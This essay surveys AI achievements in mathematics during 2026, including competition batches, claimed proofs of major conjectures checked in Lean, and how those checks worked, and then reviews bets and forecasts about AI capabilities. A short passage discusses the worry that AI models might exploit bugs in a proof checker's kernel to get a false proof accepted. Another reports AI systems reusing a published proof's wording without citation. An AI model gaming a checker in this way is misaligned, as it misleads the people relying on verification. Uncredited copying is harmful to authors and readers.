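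The first problem that AI solved was one of the moderately interesting ones. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with getting the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then ran the problem in its own harness, where models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic solved it at least some of the time, so Barreto and Price probably did not supply the key idea themselves.

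Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, though only OpenAI had done so as of Epoch AI's most recent statement. A company with a verifier can keep submitting answers until one passes, so a pass would show that its model can solve the problem, but not how reliably.

First Proof instead uses problems that the contributing mathematicians have already solved, keeping the solutions private. The organizers therefore know that each problem has a fairly short solution. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project, explains that the project tests only the last and best-defined stage of research, after somebody has found the right question. The organizers cannot yet test whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or definitions, which they consider at least as important.

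Each batch has had ten problems:

| Batch | Who ran the systems | Marking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The participants | No formal marking | The best systems solved about half |
| June 2026 | First Proof | Two or three experts per solution | Four systems together solved seven |
| October 2026 | First Proof | Two or three experts per solution | The best of five systems solved nine |

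In the first batch, anyone could try the problems for a week, and nobody checked how much people had helped the AI systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes much stricter rules. The organizers ran every system themselves on freshly rented computers. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them without further human input, using only publicly available models. Thirty experts then marked the solutions under code names, so they didn't know which system had written which.

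Before the test, the contributors tried their problems on several leading models, none of which solved any of the final ten. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this filter lowers the first scores. The total of seven solved problems includes every problem that at least one of the four systems got right.

The solutions varied widely in originality. One system solved a problem about random processes with an approach that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had already published for a similar problem. Some of their solutions borrowed the published paper's terminology and even its labels without citing it, which Abouzaid and colleagues say would count as plagiarism in a human. No system made substantial progress on another geometry problem.

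The referees often found that the systems worked through routine steps in great detail but rushed through the hardest one. Language models had shown a similar weakness on the 2025 mathematical olympiad problems. The referees sometimes disagreed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) excluded one error-prone system and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of about 30 solutions, of which 13 were flawed and 3 correct.

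*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results of the third batch. Marks ran from −1 to 1, with zero for declining to answer, so bluffing was risky. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, and ProofCouncil, a harness academics built around public models, solved nine. The other three systems solved four, three and none. The problems were new, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with those from June, but a single system did better than four together had in June.

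### From May to November 2026

While First Proof was testing public models on short problems, companies were using their own models on famous ones. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years and concerns how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a system of polynomial formulas can be reversed. He said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. On 1 August OpenAI added solutions to ten more problems, which the mathematician Daniel Litt called "a big deal", according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

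It is hard to tell how much people contributed to these results. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that nobody had published the prompts and conversations that led to them, and that the people involved were probably skilled mathematicians who could have steered the search.

In September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. The problem was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists the result among formally checked theorems as "Navier-Stokes forced blowup", meaning that the equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. The announcement started a heated dispute about how much credit belonged to human mathematicians, which De Toffoli and Duede recount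 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

OpenAI's next release left much less room for that dispute. On 6 October it published hundreds of results, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to the company, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. People chose the problems and wrote the prompts, but in most cases they didn't guide the work.

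Unlike the earlier announcements, the October release also included the number of problems tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI listed 63% of these, about 234 problems, as fully solved, or 6% of those it tried. Most of the other published results were for special cases.

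Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost as much, OpenAI spent between $1,700 and $17,000 for every problem it fully solved. That is a low price for research, but several times the cost of the successful attempts alone. OpenAI provided the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check most of the process. It withdrew three papers because of a sign error and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

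Then, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum has a finite value only for some s, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers always stay close to their expected distribution. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of other results that assume the conjecture is true.

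Alpöge had a much larger role than the people behind most of the October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasted OpenAI's single prompts with Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't released.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had worked out how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. The proof builds on a method that the mathematician Stepanov had used on a related problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. That method depends on multiplicity, which is hard to find among whole numbers. The ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating multiplicity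 with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line."

His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result he later used, to 16 November. The proof therefore drew on work by a human expert, Claude and an OpenAI model. It is good evidence of what Claude can do with a specialist, but weaker evidence of what it could have done alone.

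### What the checkers verified

Alpöge published the proof only as a Lean program of about 17 million lines. Nobody has read all of it, but a day later *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement from the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. The statement followed four questions that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier on his blog, Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

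Buzzard first asks whether the theorem in the code is the one people have in mind. He gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

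For the Riemann hypothesis, this question was easy to answer. Experts had checked the statement in Mathlib long before. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the statement, which is two lines long. The question can be much harder to answer for other theorems. When the company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who had read them all carefully.

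Next, the code has to compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company lent him a larger one. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that the code compiled.

The code must also prove the intended theorem, not a weaker one. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the file covered more. To check this for the Riemann hypothesis, the community put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

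Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the checker. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which must approve every step. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, including several in the kernel, and that some people worried a model might use one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an AI agent try this without being told to, but he still set out to build a checker called con-leche, with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

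Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote most of this checker, con-leche, and proved it consistent, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). So Anthropic's model helped build one of the programs that approved Anthropic's proof. That would be worrying if con-leche were the only check, but Lean's official kernel had checked con-leche's consistency proof. Sutherland also ran the Riemann proof through two other independently written checkers, and both accepted it. He found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no hidden assumptions.

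These checks make an error in the proof extremely unlikely. They covered only the logic, so they couldn't show which parts came from Alpöge or what the main ideas were.

### Why nobody has a fully readable proof

A Lean proof records every tiny inference, but human readers need to know which ones matter. Alpöge produced a version in ordinary prose but considered it too long and unreadable to publish. He first said it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called that number a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages. Alpöge says he hasn't yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof, and he plans to write a proper account once he has.

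Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, or 76,000 in a compact edition. More than 98% of the original code was therefore unnecessary. This weakens any suspicion that the proof had to be so long because Claude worked through cases by brute force, as Deep Blue did with chess positions.

Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page guide, written with three AI models, that tries to present the argument in the style of classical number theory. It still assumes 13 intermediate claims. The Lean code covers the whole argument, but readers can't yet follow all of it in ordinary mathematical language.

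A proof attempt by a human that appeared on the same day had the opposite problem, because mathematicians could read it but it wasn't a proof. Alessandro Masullo had been working on the Riemann hypothesis independently, and a colleague posted his 940-page draft. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their AI agents translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

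AI proofs can be short. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reported that Anthropic had posted a five-page paper signed by Claude. The paper constructs a bounded linear operation on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space that maps no smaller part of that space into itself, which settles the decades-old question of whether such an operation exists. Computer checkers accepted a formal version. The usual complaint about the Riemann proof doesn't apply here because experts can read five pages themselves.

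### A turning point or an empty triumph

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realized that AI had "overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Yates compares it to Move 37, a famous move that AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol. The comparison captures the surprise, but AlphaGo chose its moves alone, whereas Claude had Alpöge's help. The best public model solved only two of Bloom's 68 Erdős problems without help. The claim that AI has overtaken people is easier to defend for the strongest internal models working with experts than for AI in general.

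The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, saw another reason to treat this proof differently. The earlier successes might have been on famous problems that happened to be easy for machines, but people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, and forecasters hadn't expected a proof until about 2035. This is a good answer to the worry about unreported failures, because nobody could have chosen the target after seeing which problems AI solved. The Clay Institute's list provides a similar check, since mathematicians chose its problems in 2000. Six of them were still open at the start of 2026, and AI had helped to solve two of those by the end of November.

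Yudkowsky also expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test. He may be right, but the proof is weak evidence for this because few fields have a checker as strict as Lean.

Many mathematicians were less pleased. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said, in a remark McBurnett quotes from The Register. Buzzard didn't doubt that the proof was valid, but he complained that a certificate of correctness doesn't give mathematicians the ideas they usually want from a proof, which explain the result and help with the next one.

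De Toffoli and Duede turn this complaint into a philosophical argument. They argue that people should be able to share and understand a proof. Readers of an ordinary proof can in principle check it without trusting anybody, which gives them their own reason to believe the theorem. They conclude that an unreadable formal proof is an empty triumph, even if it contains no mistakes.

Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks on the Riemann proof, so nobody has to take Alpöge's word for it. Anyone who does so must still trust the software, but mathematicians have accepted computer-assisted results since 1976, when a program checked more cases of the four-colour theorem than people could by hand. De Toffoli and Duede are still right that rerunning a program doesn't help anyone understand why the theorem holds.

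But their argument is about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't settle what Claude can do. Even if everyone agreed to call Claude's 17 million lines a "certificate" instead of a proof, a system that couldn't reason would be just as unlikely to produce them. The objection is relevant to only one of Claude's abilities, explaining an argument well, which Claude hadn't yet shown for this proof.

Tao separated these two issues before the Riemann proof existed. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the written version of his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) asks readers to assume that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research problems, and then asks what mathematicians want from a solution. They want someone to find and verify a proof, but they also want a clear explanation, other experts who absorb the ideas, and eventually a place for the result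 in textbooks. In the past, finding a proof usually led to all the rest, so mathematicians could reward just that first step.

AI breaks that connection because it can produce proofs faster than people can digest them. Tao calls this a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". He thought a machine might soon produce a verified proof of a major result that nobody could explain. He also found that current models explain things poorly, dwelling on trivial points and rushing through the interesting ones. Alpöge found a comic example in the prose version of his own proof, where the first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2.

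Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something, and more for explaining, refereeing and organizing what others have found. He suggests that nobody should publish a result, even one with a computer-verified proof, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, which Alpöge couldn't yet have done in November.

If mathematicians take Tao's advice, solving an open problem will bring less prestige, whether a person or a machine does it, but a new proof would be as strong evidence of reasoning as before. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that Martin Bridson, the Clay Institute's president, said the prize rules dated from a "pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided whether to pay for the Riemann proof.

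A much smaller problem changed the mind of Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science. In 2023 he had put twenty questions to ChatGPT and decided to leave the study of such systems to others. Early in 2026 he spent several weeks trying to split the connections of a certain grid into three round trips that each visit every point once. His friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, which found a method that worked for every grid with an odd number of points along each side. Knuth proved the method correct and published the proof as *Claude's Cycles* (2026), where he said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. Hardly anyone else had heard of the problem, but Knuth knew from his own attempts how hard it was.

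## Predictions and bets about what AI would fail to do

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was a long way off. He had asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Nobody spoke at first. Then two panellists tentatively named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and a score of 80 or 90% on the Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles on which programs were then getting 50 to 60%.

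Both answers were right. The two years ran out around the end of 2018, months before any program passed 80% on the schemas. The dishwasher task remained unsolved for much longer, and in 2025 robots still couldn't do it reliably at close to human speed.

Yudkowsky cared more about the panellists' silence. He argued that people who claim to know what AI won't do for decades should have a long list of things it won't do for two years. The challenge is fair, but the panellists had other reasons to hesitate. They had to identify the edge of what is possible, which is harder than naming something safely beyond it. Demis Hassabis was also in the room, and Yudkowsky remarked that DeepMind might then have done whatever they named.

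Yudkowsky had misjudged AI himself. In a 2017 comment on the economics site Econlib, he wrote that he had lost a bet of several thousand dollars the year before, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

### Olympiad gold

In early 2022 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put it at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. Under the terms Christiano set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI had to be built before the contest and keep to its time limits.

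Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation instead of money, and Christiano calculated how much. Yudkowsky thought an AI gold medal twice as likely as Christiano did, so a gold would favour him by a likelihood ratio of 2. If no AI won gold, the ratio would favour Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. An observer who initially trusted both men equally would give Yudkowsky 67% of their trust after a gold, but Christiano only 52% after four years without one. Christiano suggested that readers adjust their trust this way, but later withdrew the advice because neither man had thought about the question for long.

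He also wrote that a gold, which would lose him the bet, would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. A silver or bronze would not change either estimate.

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet when Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, settled its market on the question. If AI had first succeeded that autumn, he and Yudkowsky would have argued about who had won, because they had described the deadline differently. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano explained in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he meant an AI built before the contest.

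Christiano had given AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and the systems that won gold in 2025 all failed on problem 6, which is usually the hardest. Although Yudkowsky won, he had also thought a gold unlikely. One trader thought the Manifold market's 58% was far too high and bet it down to 40%.

People who had followed the models up to the summer of 2025 learned little from the gold medal, though it was big news to anyone who still held Christiano's 2022 views. Epoch AI pointed out that Google had already announced in May 2025 that a model had solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad.

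### Exams and pictures

ChatGPT got a D on a labour economics midterm that Bryan Caplan set his students at George Mason University in autumn 2022. Caplan doubted that AI would soon do much better, because by his estimate at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. A reader replied that someone who always doubts new technologies for this reason will be right 95% of the time but miss every one that changes the world.

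*AI Bet!* gives the terms of a wager between Caplan and Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice. The AI may take each exam once, and Caplan will mark its answers as he marks his students' answers. If it gets an A on at least five exams, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett loses the $500 he paid in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam or its marking was unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok.

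Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. The cutoff for an A was 60, and only three students had done better. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He suspected at first that his blog post about the exam had entered the training data, but GPT-4 also got an A on a new exam, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

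Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him, but he didn't concede. He thought he still had a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck, and inflation was reducing what he would have to repay. Neither man appears to have announced a settlement since, so the bet is still formally open in December 2026.

Barnett had himself bet as a sceptic the year before. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), he and Tamay Besiroglu challenged people who thought that AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if AI achieved no more than one feat on a list by the end of 2025. The list included olympiad gold, high scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks, and a robot that washes dishes and puts them away. By November 2022 Barnett thought he would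 probably lose, and two months later he bet against Caplan. He conceded the earlier bet in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded in December.

Another bet, made in June 2022, was about image generators. They often put the right things in a picture but combined them wrongly, for example by putting a fox's lipstick on an astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander expected better language models to fix this. A commenter called Vitor thought the fix would require a real internal model of the world, and that solving the problem fully might be as hard as building general AI.

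Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes his $100 bet on how well AI could illustrate five prompts. One asked for a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

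Alexander claimed victory after three months, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected, and a team of professional image raters found that Imagen had succeeded on only one of the five prompts. Another model got two right in January 2024. At the deadline, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

Vitor conceded but objected to how Alexander had behaved. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander apologized for slightly changing the terms to suit the models' limits and for announcing victory twice without consulting Vitor.

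The terms were generous to the AI. A model that gets 6.7% of its pictures right has an even chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5), and therefore an even chance of succeeding on three or more of the five prompts. The generous terms don't cast much doubt on the final result, because 4o's winning pictures all came on the first try.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won his bet but rejected Alexander's suggestion that AI had "mastered" composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus also found new failures within an hour. When he asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, it failed four times in a row.

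Alexander replied that 4o also did well on fresh prompts of about the same difficulty, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation. He had already reported that it failed to draw a much more complicated picture of a fox. Together, these results suggest only that models had become good at scenes with a few elements, but not many. That was still far more progress than Vitor had expected.

### Marcus against Musk and Brundage

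In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, explain that the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer and that others brought the pool to $500,000. Musk would have to show AI doing at least three of five things:

- follow a film and explain its characters' motives
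- do the same for a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Musk hadn't replied by 3 June and doesn't appear to have accepted the challenge since. The list is still useful as a record of what Marcus thought in 2022 that AGI should involve. AI companies have since produced enormous computer-checked proofs, so the last task on the list looks much closer to being achieved than it did then.

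Two years later, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus rejected the forecast in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stakes to $10 million. Marcus was right, because at the end of 2025 AI still could not do many things that capable people do.

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, lists the ten tasks in their bet. Four are things one might expect of ordinary adults, such as following a new film or learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require expert skill, and four would challenge the most capable people. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. They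 left out cooking and other physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

At those odds, the bet is fair to Brundage only if he is about 91% sure of winning (20,000/22,000). But both men promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the outcome affects only who picks the charities. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks, so AI must succeed at one or more of three very hard ones: producing Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

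The judges have not announced a ruling, and the bet has a year left. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results from October 2026 might help Brundage, because in most cases nobody guided the model after the prompt. The judges would have to decide whether any of these results is "paradigm-shifting". Their wide discretion is probably unavoidable with tasks like these, but it means two reasonable panels could reach different verdicts.

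### What groups of forecasters expected

Group forecasts depend less on one person's stubbornness or bad luck. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a forecasting contest that included MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. The forecasters expected the best score to rise from about 7% to 12.7% by the middle of 2022 and not to pass 50% until 2025, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022. Steinhardt's student Alexander Wei predicted a score of 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic, but that month he announced OpenAI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

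Survey forecasts about AI can depend heavily on wording. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed 352 machine learning researchers. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked about every occupation, and their combined forecast was 121 years, even though occupations are made up of tasks. This second group had just estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, which may have pushed their final answer later. In a similar survey in 2023, the forecast for every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before.

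On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and about 2035 a week before Alpöge's announcement in November. Mowshowitz cautions that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier, but nowhere near as early as 2026. Claude did no better, putting the chance of a proof within a certain 40-day period at 0.05% and adding that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated.

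Mowshowitz thinks people then overcorrected. Within about a week, traders on a real-money market raised the probability from 5% to more than 50% that before 2028 someone would settle P versus NP, the central open question about the limits of computation.

Groups can also be too optimistic. At the end of 2022, Metaculus opened a question on whether an image model would win Alexander's bet during 2023. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) records a forecast of 90% from 85 people, but no model won the bet until 2025.

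The table compares some of these forecasts with what happened. It includes Herbert Simon's chess prediction because hopeful forecasts have a long history too.

| Forecast | Expected date | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | by 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too optimistic |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: 50% on MATH | about 2025 | June 2022 | about 3 years too cautious |
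| Metaculus users, 2022: a model wins the image bet | 2023 | June 2025 | about 18 months too optimistic |
| Caplan, 2023: AI gets an A on about half his exams | 2029 | first A in 2023 | up to 6 years too cautious |
| Musk, 2024: AI is smarter than any one human | end of 2025 | not by then | too optimistic |
| Metaculus users, November 2026: proof of the Riemann hypothesis | about 2035 | November 2026 | about 9 years too cautious |

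These few cases can't show which kind of error is more common. But the forecasts among them that proved too cautious all concern exams or mathematics, where answers are relatively easy to mark.

### How to write a prediction that can teach something

The disputes over these bets show that the terms need to specify an exact task, a deadline, an independent judge, and rules about tools and attempts. An exact task and a deadline would have prevented the confusion over the olympiad. An independent judge corrected Alexander in 2022, when he was too eager to declare victory. The rules about tools and attempts matter because succeeding once in ten tries is much easier than succeeding on the first, and because a human helper may do the difficult part.

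A bet from August 2026 shows how to word a prediction carefully, though it concerns the economy instead of a test. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) asks whether inflation-adjusted US output per person will grow by at least 15% in one year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound after a slump won't count. One side has staked $60,000 against the other's $240,000, which is a fair bet for someone who thinks such growth has a 20% chance.

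Few bettors say beforehand how losing would change their views. Christiano did, which showed that he regarded the olympiad as evidence about how soon powerful AI might come. Vitor linked the image prompts to a broad claim about world models, but the terms of the bet left open whether a loss would count against that claim. Marcus and Alexander later argued about this question.

In his reply to Alexander, Marcus predicted that failures of composition would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He gave a date but didn't define "easy", so both sides could claim to have won. The prediction could be written like this (the terms are invented):

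| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | People outside AI write 100 new prompts and keep them secret. Each prompt names four figures in order from left to right and gives each one an unusual property. |
| Pass mark | The model makes one picture per prompt and gets every detail right in at least 90 of them. |
| Judges | Three people mark the AI's pictures mixed with human illustrators' drawings, without knowing which are which. The majority decides. |
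| Tools | Any publicly available model may take part, and it may check and redraw its own work. It gets no human help and can spend at most $5 per picture. |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| What changes | If the model scores 90 or more, the sceptic drops the claim that language models have a built-in limit here. If it scores below 60, the optimist drops the claim that they have mastered such scenes. |

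Keeping the prompts secret addresses Marcus's objection about training data, and the human drawings show whether the pass mark is reasonable. Chance typically moves a score on 100 prompts by three to five points, so with a gap between 60 and 90 it would hardly ever reverse the verdict. If the score fell in between, both people could keep their views, as they would have agreed in advance.

### Which predictions people remember

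People retell failed predictions more readily than correct ones. It makes a good story when AI does something that someone said it would never do, but few articles report that robots still can't unload a dishwasher. For example, Yudkowsky told the story of his panel to show how little experts could foresee, although both predictions in it came true.

A list of settled bets will make sceptics look worse than they are. Someone who bets that AI won't do something by 2029 can lose at any time before then, but can't win until the deadline. Suppose sceptics make ten such bets in 2023 and will eventually win five. By 2026 they may already have lost three or four, but they can't have won any. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded at least two years early, while Marcus can't beat Brundage until the end of 2027. The list will make optimists such as Musk look better than they are, because their failed forecasts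 become obvious only when the date passes.

The choice of tasks also favours AI. The researcher Ajeya Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she chose some of her test tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that this also makes them easier for AI. Developers can train a model on any task that a program can mark. A task like planning a wedding is harder to turn into a clear bet and harder to train a model on.

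Cotra reduced the problem of selective memory by publishing ten predictions together in January 2026 and scoring all of them in August. She had given AI about an 80% chance of achieving each of five easier feats by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. By August, she judged that AI had achieved or probably achieved three of the easier feats: finishing a Pokémon game, making a simple story game and solving the hardest olympiad problem. One of the harder feats was producing a mathematics paper good enough for a top journal. She thought AI had met that prediction "in spirit", since it had produced the mathematics but perhaps couldn't yet write the paper by itself. AI was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests.

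With more than four months left, those results fit her probabilities fairly well, though she concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. In her review of 2025 for Planned Obsolescence, by contrast, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her forecast.

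## Whether it is fair to raise the standard after a test is passed

When Scott Alexander won his bet on image generators, Marcus accepted the result but disagreed with Alexander about what it showed. People who dislike this kind of reply call it moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for success after someone has met it. AI researchers have made this complaint about their critics for more than fifty years.

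### An old saying with two meanings

Writers usually attribute the best-known version, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", to John McCarthy. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, found no one who credited him with it until October 2011, just after he died. Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman all relied on a 2012 article for the attribution in their popular books.

The idea dates back to at least 1971, when Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, quoted his colleague Bertram Raphael as calling AI a collective name for problems that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. By 1982 people in the field were joking, "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI."

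In 1979 Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler's *CV* gives the line as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" and dates it to about 1970. Tesler was mocking people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence.

Hofstadter's version is about the name of a research field. O'Toole explains that programs for integrating functions and factoring polynomials worked so well that they stopped being part of AI and became part of the study of algorithms. That could happen without anyone changing their mind about what thinking is. Tesler's own version is about intelligence. So is the historian Pamela McCorduck's 1979 remark that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking".

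These sayings show that people in the field noticed a pattern, but not how often the critics were wrong. For example, the critics McCorduck described may have been right that a program can play checkers without thinking.

### What reading about AI does to people

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin suspected that raising the standard protects people's sense of being special. When AlphaGo was beating the best Go players, Santoro and Monin noticed that people discussing the news often turned to what AI still couldn't do.

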